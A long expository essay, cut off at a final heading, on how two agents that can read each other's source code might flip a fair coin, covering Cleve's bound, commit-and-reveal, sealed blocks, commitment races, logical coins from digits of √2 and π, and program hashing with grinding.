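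Without a judge, the parties need a rule for what happens when one of them stops. Suppose if Alice hangs up, Bob tosses his own coin and both accept the result. Alice then opens her commitment when she has won and hangs up when she has lost, which gives her a second chance. She gets the car with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.

*Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (Cleve, 1986) proves that a better protocol can reduce this advantage but never remove it. The theorem covers protocols in which an honest party always ends up with a bit, even if the other party goes silent. If such a protocol has r rounds and two honest parties agree with probability 1/2 + ε, one of the parties can cheat to bias the other's bit by at least ε/(4r + 1). If honest parties always agree, ε is 1/2 and the bound is 1/(8r + 2), or about 1.2 percentage points with ten rounds.

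The proof considers the bit that each party would fall back on if the other stopped at a given point. Before the first message, the two fallback bits are independent because the parties haven't communicated. By the end they must agree, so some message along the way must make them agree more often. To exploit that message, a cheating party that wants the other to output 0 follows the protocol up to the critical round, then computes its own fallback bit as a preview of the other party's. If the bit is 0, it sends one more message before stopping, and if the bit is 1, it stops at once. Cleve lists 4r cheating strategies of this kind, one for each combination of party, round and desired bit, and adds one that stops at the very start. None of these strategies requires breaking any codes. He shows that their average bias is at least ε/(4r + 1), so at least one must achieve that bias.

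The same paper describes a protocol that limits how much Bob can gain by stopping early. Bob commits to a list of random bits in advance. In each of r rounds, Alice sends a random bit, Bob opens the next bit on his list, and they XOR the two. The majority of these results decides the flip. If Bob stops, Alice fills in the remaining bits at random. By stopping, Bob can suppress only one result that he has seen and dislikes, and one result matters only when the rest are almost tied, so his advantage is on the order of 1/√r. *On the Complexity of Fair Coin Flipping* (Haitner, Makriyannis and Omri, 2021) reports that Moran, Naor and Segev later used oblivious transfer, a stronger cryptographic tool, to reduce this to the order of 1/r, which matches Cleve's bound.

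Alice and Bob can avoid the problem if they accept a weak coin flip. Cleve's bound depends on requiring that the honest party end up with a nearly fair bit even when the other walks away. Maji, Prabhakaran and Sahai (2011), in *On the Computational Complexity of Coin Flipping*, point out that the parties can count walking away, or getting caught cheating, as a loss. If Alice hangs up, Bob gets the car. She can still bias the result by refusing to open, but only against herself. The same rule completes a second mechanism by Solan and colleagues, which gives exact odds but may run forever if one side deviates. A deviating player cannot raise the probability of any outcome, and if the mechanism never stops, the record of moves shows who deviated, and that player loses.

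A and B need only a weak flip to choose the colour of one sky, so Cleve's bound does not rule it out. They don't need a judge either, because B can read A's program to see whether A will open its commitment after losing.

### Without secrets

Transparency makes refusal easier to deal with, but it undermines the commitment. Alice has a number that Bob cannot read and a random source that he cannot predict. A could lack either one and still have the other.

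Suppose first that A still has an unpredictable source, but B can read A's memory. A plays Alice's part and B plays Bob's, and the sky is purple if B guesses the sign correctly. A picks 10 and sends 23. B reads the 10 in A's memory, calculates that its sign is +1 and replies "+1". A opens its commitment, the 10 passes the square check, and the sky is purple. If A had picked 32, B would have replied "−1" and the sky would still have been purple. The messages are identical to those of an honest B that guessed correctly. Encrypting the 10 would not help, because A needs the key to open the commitment later, and the key is in A's memory too.

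A might instead try to make B commit first and then read B's value. But if each program waits for the other's value before choosing its own, the procedure may have no result. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, one player in the prisoner's dilemma commits to matching the other's move and the other commits to doing the opposite, so no pair of moves fits both commitments. One agent therefore has to settle its bit first, which lets the other dictate the result.

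If A has an unpredictable source of randomness, it can still keep B from learning its bit in time by waiting to toss until B has fixed its own bit. A then uses whatever comes up. B can search A's memory before the toss, but A's bit isn't there yet, so A doesn't need to keep a lasting secret. B can also confirm from A's program that A will use the result honestly.

Now take away the unpredictable source as well. However late A makes its choice, the choice comes out of a computation that somebody else can run first. Suppose A's program computes its bit by some elaborate method and B's designer reads the program before writing B:

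- The designer runs A's program and learns that A's bit will be 1.
- Purple requires the two bits to differ, so the designer writes B with the bit 0 built in.
- A commits to its 1 and B commits to its 0, and neither looks inside the other's commitment.
- Both open, both check, and the XOR is 1. The sky is purple.

If A's bit had come out as 0, the designer would have built in a 1. B's bit Y therefore depends on X, so the first line of the two-line proof no longer holds. B itself does nothing wrong. It opens its commitment when it should and never reads A's value, and A can verify both from B's code. A reply in *Can agents coordinate on randomness without outside sources* raises the same problem for a related scheme.

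Adding rounds doesn't fix this, because the designer can try out whole conversations with a copy of A, find one that ends in purple, and write B to follow it.

### Tossing the coin before anyone reads

Commit-and-reveal works for fully transparent programs if their designers toss the coins early enough. The designers need to keep their bits secret only until both programs are final.

Suppose the two designers agree on the text of a program with one blank. Each tosses a coin in private, writes 0 or 1 in the blank according to the result, and submits the program. Nobody can read either text until both are submitted. When the programs run, each checks that the other's text matches its own outside the blank. If it does, the program takes the XOR of the two bits and acts on it. In fight-or-relinquish, for example, A fights and B relinquishes if the XOR is 0, and the reverse happens if it is 1.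 If the texts differ outside the blank, the program fights.

Each side expects a payoff of 5. A designer who writes a different bit in the blank doesn't change the odds, because the other designer's bit is a fair toss. A designer who alters the rest of the text gets at most 2, because the other program then fights. Neither designer can steer the result, even though the programs have no random source when they run and can read each other's source code.

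This follows Kalai and colleagues, who have players draw their dial numbers when choosing their devices. They remark that randomising in one's head before choosing a device may be less demanding than building a device that randomises.

Kalai and colleagues also describe a game with two ways of fighting, in which one player wants to copy the other's style and the other wants to differ. A player who has to punish its opponent must therefore pick a style unpredictably. It can choose its device by tossing a coin, but the opponent's device will read the chosen device and may dodge the punishment. Kalai and colleagues exclude devices that can react in this way from their model, but suggest that a device could instead punish any opponent that reacts to its choice of style.

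The program with the blank needs the same precaution. Even without knowing anything about A, B's designer could fill the blank with an instruction to look up A's bit and use the opposite. The programs must therefore accept only a plain 0 or 1 in the blank and treat anything else as a change to the text. A can check this by reading B.

A cannot check when B's designer filled in the blank. A is protected if A's bit was a fair toss and B's designer fixed B before learning that bit. The designer need not have tossed a coin, and could even have written a thousand drafts of B, because without A's bit the designer could not tell which draft would win. But if the designer had a hint about A's bit that was right three times in four, purple would come up three times in four.

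In a program game, simultaneous submission guarantees the right order. Two companies in the same world could guarantee it themselves by exchanging commitments to their entire programs before either reveals its own. This is Blum's protocol applied to the designers instead of the agents. Samin's agents have neither safeguard, and no designer privately tossed a coin for A.

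## Agreeing not to read part of the other's code

A and B cannot hide anything from each other, but they could agree that each will visibly leave part of the other's program unread while they settle on a rule for turning the unread parts into a bit. They would then read those parts and compute the bit. Samin described this scheme when he first asked his question, but rejected it in the same paragraph.

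Suppose each program ends with a block of 1,000 bits that it uses only for the coin flip. A block's parity is 0 if it contains an even number of 1s and 1 otherwise. The agents will XOR the two parities, and the sky will be green if the result is 0 and purple if it is 1. Neither agent reads the other's block until they have fixed this rule. A and B exchange no messages, so the rule is fixed once each can see, from the rest of the other's program, that the other will follow it.

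B has to accept the labels before it knows which colour they will give, which was not the case with the coin on A's table. An agent may know its own block, because the result also depends on the other agent's block. Each block is like a sealed envelope, except that the other agent could read it and has to choose not to.

### Checking that nobody has looked

A can check that B is keeping the agreement by reading B's program up to the block. A finds every instruction that fetches A's text and confirms that none of them reaches A's block too early. A also searches B's memory for a copy of A's block or its parity, in case B read the block earlier. A should also be suspicious if B will accept the rule only with the labels assigned one way, because that preference may come from having already read A's block.

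A has to do all this without reading B's block, where B could hide an instruction to peek. The visible part of B must therefore treat the block only as data, counting its 1s and never running it as code. A can confirm this from the visible part alone. It can't run B from start to finish, because that would load the block, but it can run B with a block of zeros instead. It would be better to prove that B behaves the same way up to the moment of agreement whatever the block contains.

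If A catches B peeking, it can refuse the lottery. In fight-or-relinquish, that leaves B with 2 instead of an expected 5.

### A designer who looked first

None of these checks covers whoever built B, so Samin rejected the scheme. The attack that defeated commit-and-reveal also works here, even if B keeps its agreement not to read part of the other agent's code.

Suppose A's block contains 503 ones, so its parity is 1. If B's designer has read that block and wants the result to be purple, they can fill B's block with arbitrary bits, count the ones, and flip one bit if the count is odd. B still passes A's inspection, because the rest of its code would accept the labels either way round.

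The designer can run A to find out which rules A will accept and which part of B it will leave unread. If B were willing to accept any labels, A might choose them based on B's visible code, but the designer can run that calculation too.

This is the pre-commitment problem. B's promise not to look doesn't bind a designer who read A before creating B. B may make the promise honestly, without knowing that anyone ever read A.

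A can't discover the designer's trick by studying B more closely. A designer who has never seen A might toss a coin to decide the parity of B's block, while another who has read A might deliberately make the parity 0. If the coin also gives 0, the two designers can produce the same program, bit for bit, and any analysis A runs on it will give the same answer in both cases. A comment explaining that a coin decided the block wouldn't help, because a dishonest designer could add the same comment.

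The result is A's only clue to whether the block was rigged, and it is a weak one. Suppose A believes that one in ten of the designers on B's side has read A and rigged the block to give purple, while the rest tossed a coin. The probability of purple is then 0.1 + 0.9 × ½ = 0.55. If the sky comes out purple and A loses, the probability that the designer rigged the block is 0.1/0.55, or about 18 per cent.

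A might do better by studying B's history. One suggestion on LessWrong is that a powerful enough mind could obtain another agent's source code by simulating its universe from the beginning up to the agent's creation. If A could do this, it would observe B's designer and might see whether the designer had a copy of A. But Samin allows B to be a simulated agent. B's designer may then be outside the world that A is studying, and B's world may have begun after the designer had finished.

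### Who saw whose program

Whether anyone controls the bit depends on what the designers knew when they fixed the two blocks.

Neither designer controls the bit if neither has seen the other's program and at least one block is hard to guess. An unread block can still be easy to guess. For example, if most designers leave the block full of zeros, a designer who knows this and wants purple can usually win by putting a single 1 in B's block.

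If one designer has read the other's finished program, that designer chooses the colour. If A's designer had read B instead, the sky would be green. Control depends on what each designer knew about the other's program, whichever was written first. A designer who finished B a thousand years before A existed still controls the bit if that designer could predict A's block correctly.

Now suppose both designers can revise their programs after seeing the other's. A's designer wants the parities to match and B's wants them to differ, so one of them always has a reason to flip a bit:

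| Latest change | A's parity | B's parity | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting programs | 0 | 0 | green |
| B's designer flips a bit | 0 | 1 | purple |
| A's designer flips a bit | 1 | 1 | green |
| B's designer flips a bit | 1 | 0 | purple |
| A's designer flips a bit | 0 | 0 | green |

After four changes, the designers are back where they started. Whoever makes the last revision controls the bit, so if there is a deadline, each designer will try to submit just before it. An unpredictable deadline could make the result fair if both designers were equally likely to make the last revision, but they would need a source of randomness to set it.

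### A rock with "green" painted on it

One reader of Samin's question pointed out that, for all A knows, B is a rock with "green" painted on it. (A likes green, so "purple" would be the worrying color.) A rock has no procedure to corrupt and will never change its answer. Samin replied that B wants to coordinate, which rules out rocks.

A can check that B isn't a rock by imagining a copy of itself with one bit of its block flipped and working out what B would do with that partner. A purple rock would still give purple, while an honest B would give the other colour because the XOR would change. The rigged B would also give the other colour, because it applies the same XOR rule as an honest B. Its designer fixed only the block, choosing one that gives purple with the partner B will actually meet.

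Excluding rocks therefore leaves out the easy case. A always gets purple against both the rigged B and the rock, but it can recognize the rock.

It isn't obvious how A should respond to a visible rock either. In insist-or-yield, an A that meets a purple rock gets 2 by choosing purple and 0 by choosing green, so it seems A should give way. But if A always gives way, designers who want purple have a reason to build rocks. The discussion of *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* uses "stone" for a player whose behaviour is fixed in a game with known payoffs. One contributor argues that an agent should swerve for a boulder if its willingness to swerve doesn't affect how many boulders it meets. Another points out that an agent that has permanently disabled itself to extract a payment may be a minion sent by something else. On this view, A should give way to a rock that is there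 by accident and resist one that somebody put there because A gives way. To tell which kind it has met, A would again need to know why its partner exists.

### Refusing only the rigged partners

No policy about which partners to accept can let A accept every honest B and refuse every rigged one. The policy has to work from B's text, and as the two designers showed, an honest B and a rigged B can have the same text, so A must accept both or refuse both.

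A could refuse every B that would give purple. No designer could then rig the lottery to make the sky purple, but A would also refuse every honest partner that had won fairly. An honest B would see from A's code that A never loses the proposed lottery, and would turn it down.

An agent can compromise by accepting unwelcome results only some of the time. A commenter on LessWrong proposed this for the ultimatum game, in which one player demands a share of a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. If the sum is $10 and the fair share is $5, the commenter would accept a demand for $6 with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demander then gets slightly less than $5 on average, so demanding $6 is worse than demanding the fair share.

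In fight-or-relinquish, suppose A accepts a losing result with probability a and otherwise fights. If the bit favours B, B gets 10 when A relinquishes and 2 when A fights, so it expects 10a + 2(1 − a), or 2 + 8a. A rigged B always gets this. An honest B gets it half the time and 0 otherwise, so it expects 1 + 4a. The rigged B expects twice as much as the honest one, whatever value A chooses for a.

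An honest B can get 2 by fighting, so it will join the lottery only if 1 + 4a is at least 2, which requires a to be at least 1/4. At that value, a rigged B still expects 4. To hold a rigged B to the 2 it could get by fighting, A would have to lower a to 0, but then an honest B would expect only 1 and wouldn't join. The method works in the ultimatum game because a demand for $6 is visibly different from a demand for $5, whereas a rigged B demands the same fair lottery as an honest one.

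Accepting with probability a also requires a random source that B's designer can't predict, and A has none. So the designer can run A on different versions of B and choose one that A accepts.

A could also accept everyone and tolerate some losses. If a fraction r of its partners are rigged and the rest are honest, A wins with probability (1 − r)/2 and expects 5(1 − r) in fight-or-relinquish, which is at least as good as fighting if r is at most 0.6. But A can't treat r as fixed, because accepting everyone gives every purple-loving designer a reason to rig. A instead needs to estimate the share of its partners whose designers were able to read A first. If it has good evidence that this share is small, accepting everyone is reasonable.

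### Racing to commit

B's designer could also read A and build a B that refuses to hold a lottery, instead of rigging one. A 2009 argument on LessWrong suggested that agents would compete to do something like this. The discussion was about Freaky Fairness, an algorithm for games whose players can all read each other's source code. *Freaky unfairness* describes how each copy of the algorithm works out what every possible group of players could secure for itself. It treats exact copies of itself as friends and all other programs as enemies. If there are no enemies, the copies divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which bases each player's share on what that player adds to each group it might join. In fight-or-relinquish, each player can secure 2 alone and the pair can secure 10, so each gets 2 + (10 − 4)/2 = 5. If the prize is indivisible, they would still need a lottery or a side payment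 to achieve those shares.

The 2009 argument was that one program might be able to prove its source code to another in a way that the receiver couldn't credibly deny having seen. The first program should then rewrite itself to commit to an unfair agreement in its own favour, and prove it has done so. If it does this first, the other program has no choice but to accept. In insist-or-yield, if B has provably committed to purple, A gets 2 by yielding and 0 by insisting. The same tactic fails in fight-or-relinquish, because if B is certain to fight, A gets 2 by fighting and 0 by relinquishing.

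Another commenter replied that this argument assumes the other side follows causal decision theory, which tells an agent to choose whichever act will have the best effects, taking everything outside its control as given. Such an agent treats B's commitment as fixed, so it yields. An agent known to refuse would get 0 whenever it had to refuse, but a designer who foresaw the refusal would have no reason to build the unfair B. The commenter added that two selfish causal decision theorists who can both commit in advance will generally end up sabotaging each other, and saw this as a reason to reject the theory. The person who made the argument asked what should replace the theory, and thought the safeguard should instead be to require consent for proofs, so that a program can prove its source code only to a receiver that takes part in the procedure. The receiver can then decline to hear about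 an unfair commitment.

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) generalizes the worry. It considers consequentialists, meaning agents that choose actions entirely for their expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such agents will threaten anyone who might give in, and will give in to credible threats, so each wants to commit before the others do. An agent is late if it has already learned of the other's commitment when it makes its choice, regardless of clock time. Agents in a hurry may therefore commit while they still know too little. In the post's example, two artificial general intelligences each resolve to punish bullies, but one counts any demand above Nash's bargaining solution as bullying and the other uses a rival formula. When they meet years later, their commitments force them into war.

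Kokotajlo said these claims were weakly held and was not certain the problem was big. The commenter with the 5/6 rule thought only agents who respond foolishly to an apparent commitment would get into such races. Someone who had worked on the problem since 2009 was less sure that it has a good solution even in theory, and couldn't see how to turn the rule for one game into a decision theory. The first commenter agreed that there was a structural difficulty neither of them knew how to resolve.

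Not looking has also been proposed as a defence in these races, because a commitment by B can't influence A if A never learns of it. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI is artificial superintelligence) originally relied on this idea: "just don't simulate the other until you commit". Within days, its author added a note reporting a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The author now claimed only that the proposed method could stop a small overlap between two sides' commitments from escalating into disaster. In an earlier discussion of Kokotajlo's post, a commenter had compared declining to simulate the other player to wearing a blindfold in a game of chicken. Kokotajlo answered that the other player can still see you. Likewise, if A refuses to read any of B, B's designer can still read all of A.

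A designer who reads the other program before finishing their own wins with the sealed blocks, but is at a disadvantage in a race to commit. If A will hold a fair lottery, it loses to a designer who has read it. But in insist-or-yield, an A that chooses green whatever B does would win against the same designer, whose best response is to write a B that also chooses green.

Suppose a fraction s of the designers on B's side have read A and choose their best response to it. The rest haven't read A, and build honest partners that hold a fair lottery with a fair A but insist on purple against a stubborn one. A fair A gets 2 from the readers and 2.5 from the others, or 2.5 − 0.5s on average. A stubborn A gets 3 from the readers and 0 from the others, or 3s on average. Being stubborn is better for A if s is above 5/7, so an A that expects that many designers to have read it has a reason to give up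 fair lotteries. B's designer may reason the same way about purple. If both designers do this and neither sees the other's program before finishing, both agents insist and the world splits.

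## Combining digits of numbers neither agent has computed

A designer who can read a sealed block can quickly find its parity by counting its 1s. One answer to Samin's question is to take the bits from arithmetic instead. A program can specify a digit, such as the trillionth decimal of √2, that nobody can learn without a lot of computation. The respondent who proposed this thought it would let two agents produce a fair bit, at least in principle.

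Each agent chooses a computable real number and a position in its expansion where it has no reason to expect an odd digit rather than an even one. It then uses the other agent's program to find out which digit that agent chose, and computes both digits. Each agent XORs the parities of the two digits to get the coin flip, checks that the other hasn't cheated, and acts on the flip.

Suppose A chooses the 12th decimal of √2 and B chooses the 7th decimal of π, and pretend that neither has calculated that far. Using whole numbers, A can take the square root of 2 × 10²⁴ and drop the fraction to get 1,414,213,562,373. The last digit, 3, is A's digit. π begins 3.14159265, so B's digit is 6. An odd digit counts as 1 and an even digit as 0, so the XOR is 1 and the sky is purple. If B had chosen the 8th decimal of π, which is 5, the sky would have been green.

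The thought experiment in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* uses the millionth digit of π as the coin in a deal between an agent that wants paperclips and one that wants staples. Anyone with a laptop can confirm in seconds that this digit is odd, so A and B couldn't use it. Real agents would have to choose digits much further out.

### How a settled fact can serve as a coin

The 12th decimal of √2 is always 3, so it isn't obvious how it could serve as a fair coin. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) describes two reasons why someone who knows a computer's program might not know its output. They have empirical uncertainty if the output depends on a coin toss they didn't see, and only an observation can remove it. They have logical uncertainty if they haven't worked out the answer yet, for example when the program computes the parity of the 87,653rd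 digit of π, and thinking for longer can remove it.

Standard probability theory does not allow for logical uncertainty. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, a reasoner must be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, because it follows from arithmetic. A reasoner who obeyed the rules of probability perfectly would therefore already know every digit of π and could not use one as a coin flip.

A and B have limited computing power. If an agent can't calculate a digit and knows no shortcut, it has no more reason to expect odd than even, so it gives each a probability of 1/2. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* describes a "logical" coin flip whose outcome an agent can't calculate when it must choose its decision procedure but can calculate later. A and B need a digit like this because they have to agree to the flip before they know the result, then act on the result later.

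*Logical Induction* gives a precise account of when a probability like 1/2 is reasonable. It presents an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them each day, while a slower process produces proofs. The probability of a statement acts as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Roughly, the paper requires that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. A strategy is efficient if the number of steps it takes on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The paper calls any reasoner that meets this requirement a logical inductor.

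Consider an endless list of statements, one for each day, that are easy to write down but hard to check. In the paper's example, the nth statement is that the Ack(n, n)th digit of π is a 7, where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. In its usual form, Ack(3, 3) is 61, but Ack(4, 4) has more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe.

The paper calls such a list pseudorandom with frequency p if a fraction p of the statements are true in the long run, and the same fraction holds in every endless selection from the list that an efficient rule could make. The rule may even consult the reasoner's own prices. If P_n(φ_n) is the probability that a logical inductor gives on day n to the nth statement, the theorem is that

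P_n(φ_n) − p → 0 as n grows.

For statements of the form "this digit is odd", p would be 1/2. To see why the theorem holds, suppose the reasoner kept pricing such statements at 40 cents. A trader could buy shares at that price, wait until the digits had been computed, and make an average profit of 10 cents a share. The trader could repeat this without limit, so the reasoner would not be a logical inductor.

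This result supports treating hard digits as coins in general, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular digit will work as one. It puts no limit on how long the probabilities take to approach p. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that somebody could completely ruin a logical inductor's beliefs on day 23 and it would still be a logical inductor. A and B flip only once, and their beliefs could be that bad when they do.

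The same paper gives an example in which statements come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the parity of a single hard-to-compute digit makes all the statements in a cluster true or all of them false. A reasoner who can't predict the digits should still give each statement a probability of 1/2, but may see a billion statements in a row come out the same way. Similarly, if a billion pairs of agents all use the same two digits, every pair may consider its flip fair, but either all the As will win or all the Bs will.

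Some digits are poor coins even though they are hard to compute. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) gives an algorithm that learns the right probability for statements whose truth values look like flips of a biased coin. The test is named after Benford's law, which describes how often each digit comes first in many collections of numbers. Powers of 2 follow this law, so in the long run about 30 per cent of them begin with a 1, and about 61 per cent begin with an odd digit. If B's bit came from the first digit of an enormous power of 2, an A that didn't know the law might think the bit was fair, but the XOR would still be fair if A's own digit was.

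### What mathematicians have not proved about √2 and π

The theorem applies only to digits that look random, and mathematicians haven't shown that the digits of √2 or π do. A number is normal in a given base if all blocks of digits of the same length appear equally often in that base. *Old and new results on normality* reports that nobody knows whether π, e or √2 is normal in base 2. Nobody even knows whether 7 appears infinitely often among the decimal digits of √2.

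Mathematicians can prove much less. If √2 is normal in base 2, about half of its binary digits are 1s. Vandehey (2017), in *On the binary digits of √2*, proved that the first N binary digits include at least about √(2N) ones. For a million digits, that lower bound is about 1,400 ones, compared with the expected 500,000. According to *Ternary Digits of Powers of Two* (2025), most mathematicians expect √2 and the familiar constants to be normal in every base, but nobody has proved it for any of these numbers in any base. Hypothesis A, an unproven conjecture, would imply that π and the natural logarithm of 2 are normal in certain bases. *Abelian-normal decimal expansions* (2026) lists the normality of π and e as a major open problem.

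*Transcendence Meets Normality* (2025) suggests that if √2 and π are both normal, it is probably for very different reasons. √2 is algebraic, meaning it solves a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients (x² = 2), and π is not. This is a reason for the agents to use one number of each kind. If the digits of √2 had an exploitable pattern, the digits of π might not have it, in which case the XOR would still be fair.

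A proof of normality wouldn't show that the digits make good coins anyway. *Words and Transcendence* (2009) gives the example of the binary Champernowne number, which is the whole numbers written in binary one after another: 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on. It is normal in base 2, but anybody can predict its digits. The 9,218th digit is a 1 and the next ten are 0s, because those eleven digits are 1,024 in binary.

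A and B need a digit that nobody can predict at the time of the agreement, which is a different property from normality. For example, *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016) observes that we give each possible value of the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π a probability of 1/10, although nobody knows whether π is normal.

No one has proved that these digits are as hard to compute as they seem. In 1995, Simon Plouffe found a formula for calculating a binary digit of π without calculating the ones before it. Later digits still take more work, but few people had expected such a formula to exist, and someone who knew of a faster one could keep it secret.

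### Checking that B expected no bias

B might know much more than A about specific numbers. The respondent argued that this wouldn't help B, because B has to choose a digit that it doesn't expect to be biased, and A can read B's program to check whether B had any such expectation.

A could be even more lenient. One unpredictable input is enough to make an XOR fair, so B can have memorised any number of constants, as long as it can't predict both digits.

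It is still hard for A to confirm this. Suppose B's memory contains the number 14.14213562373, with no mention of √2. This is √200 to 11 decimal places, which has the same digits as √2 with the decimal point moved, and its last digit is A's digit. A would have to recognise every such way of storing the digit, and no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs compute the same number.

A must also find out what B expects. If B works like a logical inductor, its probabilities are explicit and A can look them up. Otherwise A has to infer them from what B would do, for example by running a copy of B to see whether it would accept either assignment of the labels and take even odds on either parity. A also has to examine how B chooses its digit, because B might have learned to skip certain positions without holding any belief about them that A could read. A must then confirm that B will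 compute both digits correctly and act on the XOR.

The respondent called this check "utterly useless in practice" because at least one of the agents would be unable to do it. One reason is that if A checks B by running everything B does, A needs at least one step for each of B's, plus some of its own, so it takes more steps than B. If B checks A in the same way, B takes more steps than A. Both can't be true, so at least one agent has to rely on a shortcut, such as a proof about the other's program.

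JBlack, a contributor to the Alignment Forum, has argued that two agents who know each other's source code can't both prove that the other's system of reasoning is consistent, meaning free of contradictions. If they could, each could run the other on its own source code to get a proof that its own system is consistent. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system that includes arithmetic, as theirs do, can prove its own consistency. At least one of the agents must therefore assume without proof that the other is consistent.

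For the coin flip, A only needs to know what B does in one short procedure, not that B would never contradict itself on any subject. If the programmers have kept the part of B that handles the flip small and separate, A may be able to check it completely. The respondent's pessimism seems right for agents whose beliefs about numbers are scattered through millions of lines of code, but not for two simple programs written with this check in mind.

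Even a perfect check covers only B. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that B's creators could still have tried several versions and kept one that suited them. In the example, designers who want purple see that A's digit is 3 and choose a B that uses the 7th decimal of π instead of the 8th. They leave no record of either digit in B's memory, so B has no expectation and passes A's check.

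### When one side can calculate further

B's designers could work out the result of this example in advance because the digits were easy to compute. If A had chosen a digit that would take them a century to compute, they could have read A's whole program and still not known which version of B to keep. This is an advantage over sealed blocks, where reading A's program is enough to rig the bit.

A is protected because B's designers don't know A's digit. Once they know it, they need only pick a digit of the right parity for B, and the first few decimals of π include both odd and even digits. Requiring B to choose a distant position too doesn't help A unless B's designers couldn't compute that digit.

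How far out should A go? Let w be the number of steps needed to compute A's digit. Suppose B's designers can perform b steps an hour and have t hours between reading A and finishing B. A can perform a steps an hour and has d hours between the agreement and the moment it must act. The digit is out of the designers' reach if w is greater than bt, and A can compute it in time if w is no greater than ad. A can find a position that meets both conditions only if

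d/t > b/a.

If both sides are equally fast and the designers had a day, A needs more than a day. If the designers are a million times faster and had an hour, A needs more than a million hours, or about 114 years. The scheme therefore suits an A that can wait a long time before deciding and whose opponents had little time.

If B is the faster agent, A can let B do the calculation and then read the result, 1,414,213,562,373, from B's memory. To check it, A confirms that its square is no more than 2 followed by 24 zeros and that the square of the next whole number is more. This doesn't save A much work, because finding a square root to a large number of digits takes only a few times as much work as a multiplication of the same size. B also learns the result before A does, so A must be sure in advance that B will honour it.

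The digit can't be too easy for either agent to compute. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* suggested that a logical coin flip should be harder to prove than simple statements about the agent. If the coin were the statement 1 = 1, an agent would have worked it out before deciding whether to make a deal. Before either can compute the digits, A and B must each be able to establish that the other will follow the procedure. In Samin's setting, they do this by simulating each other's surroundings in great detail. An agent with enough computing power for that could easily compute the trillionth decimal of √2, so they would have to use a much later digit.

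A can calculate a safe position only if it knows b and t. Two companies in the same world might be able to estimate them. If A's program became public on Monday and B's was final by Tuesday, B's designers had at most a day, and A could make a generous guess about their computers. Samin's agents have no such information, because they are in unconnected worlds with no common clock. B's designers could have studied A for a billion years before writing B. Designers with enough time and computing power can compute any digit A chooses, however distant. A can only increase the amount of computation that rigging requires and hope that few designers can do that much.

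### Choosing a digit after reading the other's choice

The procedure also has to specify when each agent makes its choice. If each agent's choice depends on the other's, the procedure may have no result, just as when each program waits for the other's bit. Suppose both agents use √2, and each agent's rule is to take the position one place beyond the other's. No pair of positions satisfies both rules. If each rule is instead to copy the other's position, any shared position satisfies both, and the rules don't determine which one they use.

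The agents could avoid this by having A choose first. B would then know, before picking its own digit, that A had picked the 12th decimal of √2. If B could compute A's digit in time, it could pick whichever of the 7th and 8th decimals of π gave the colour it wanted. If it couldn't, going second would give it no advantage. A can read B's program to see whether B does any work on A's digit before choosing its own.

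It is simpler for each agent to choose a number and digit position without looking at the other's program. A can confirm that the part of B that makes this choice never uses A's source code. But if A's choice doesn't depend on B, anyone can work it out from A alone, as if "√2, position 12" were a constant in A's code. The digit itself then stays unknown only until someone runs the w steps needed to compute it, so a designer who can run those steps before finishing B can still choose the result of the flip.

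## Hashing the two programs together

The agents don't need to choose numbers if they take the bit from the text of their two programs. A participant in the discussion of Samin's question proposed this as an obvious procedure for two agents that cannot talk. A computer stores a program as a string of bits, which an agent can read as a whole number. Each agent joins the two programs with the smaller number first, hashes the joined text and takes one bit of the result. This order makes A and B hash the same text, whereas they would get unrelated bits if each put its own program first.

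Suppose A's entire program were the character 1 and B's were the character 2. The joined text is 12, and its SHA-256 hash begins 0110 in binary. The first bit is 0, so the sky is green. If B's program were 3 instead, the hash of 13 would begin 0011, and the sky would still be green. If it were 4, the hash of 14 would begin 1000, and the sky would be purple.

This is a jointly controlled lottery in which the programs serve as the submitted numbers. A random number from A makes the result exactly fair on the dial that Kalai and colleagues use, but only approximately fair with a hash. Suppose A's designer writes N versions of A that all behave the same way and privately picks one at random. For any given B, about half of those versions give green, and the share typically differs from one half by about 1/(2√N), which is 0.05 percentage points for a million versions. B's designer could search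 for a B that does unusually well against those million versions, but even after trying a million Bs, the advantage would be about a quarter of a percentage point. A's designer can easily produce a million versions by choosing between one space and two at twenty places in the code.

A's designer may not need to toss a coin. A long program contains thousands of incidental choices, such as variable names and the wording of comments, and a designer who has never seen A can't guess them all. Getting even one letter wrong makes the hash unpredictable, so a whole program is harder to guess than a sealed block.

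### Trying drafts until one wins

The details that protect A from a designer who hasn't read it don't protect it from one who has. Paper lotteries have the same weakness. Grumbach and Riemann (2017) point out in *Distributed Random Process for a large-scale Peer-to-Peer Lottery* that the organisers of an unsupervised draw can repeat it until they get the result they want. Similarly, B's designer can add a space somewhere in B, hash the new text with A's, and repeat until the bit is 1, which is called grinding. In the example with single characters, a designer who started with 2 would succeed on the third attempt.

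Each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2, so the average number of attempts is

1 × ½ + 2 × ¼ + 3 × ⅛ + … = 2.

The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, which is 75 per cent for two attempts and 99.9 per cent for ten. With twenty attempts, the designer fails about once in a million times. A laptop can hash a program of ordinary length in well under a second, so rigging the bit takes far less work than reading A. An extra space in B would look like a typing mistake.

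A single fair bit is about the easiest thing to grind. If the agents had 20 separate disputes and used 20 bits of the same hash to settle them, B's designer would need about a million attempts, on average, to win all 20. With ten attempts, the best draft would win about 13. Samin remarked in the discussion that rigging is much less of a problem when a procedure has to determine several actions, but his own puzzle has only one. Settling that one dispute by a majority vote of many hash bits wouldn't help, because half of all drafts would still give purple.

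### When both designers can rig

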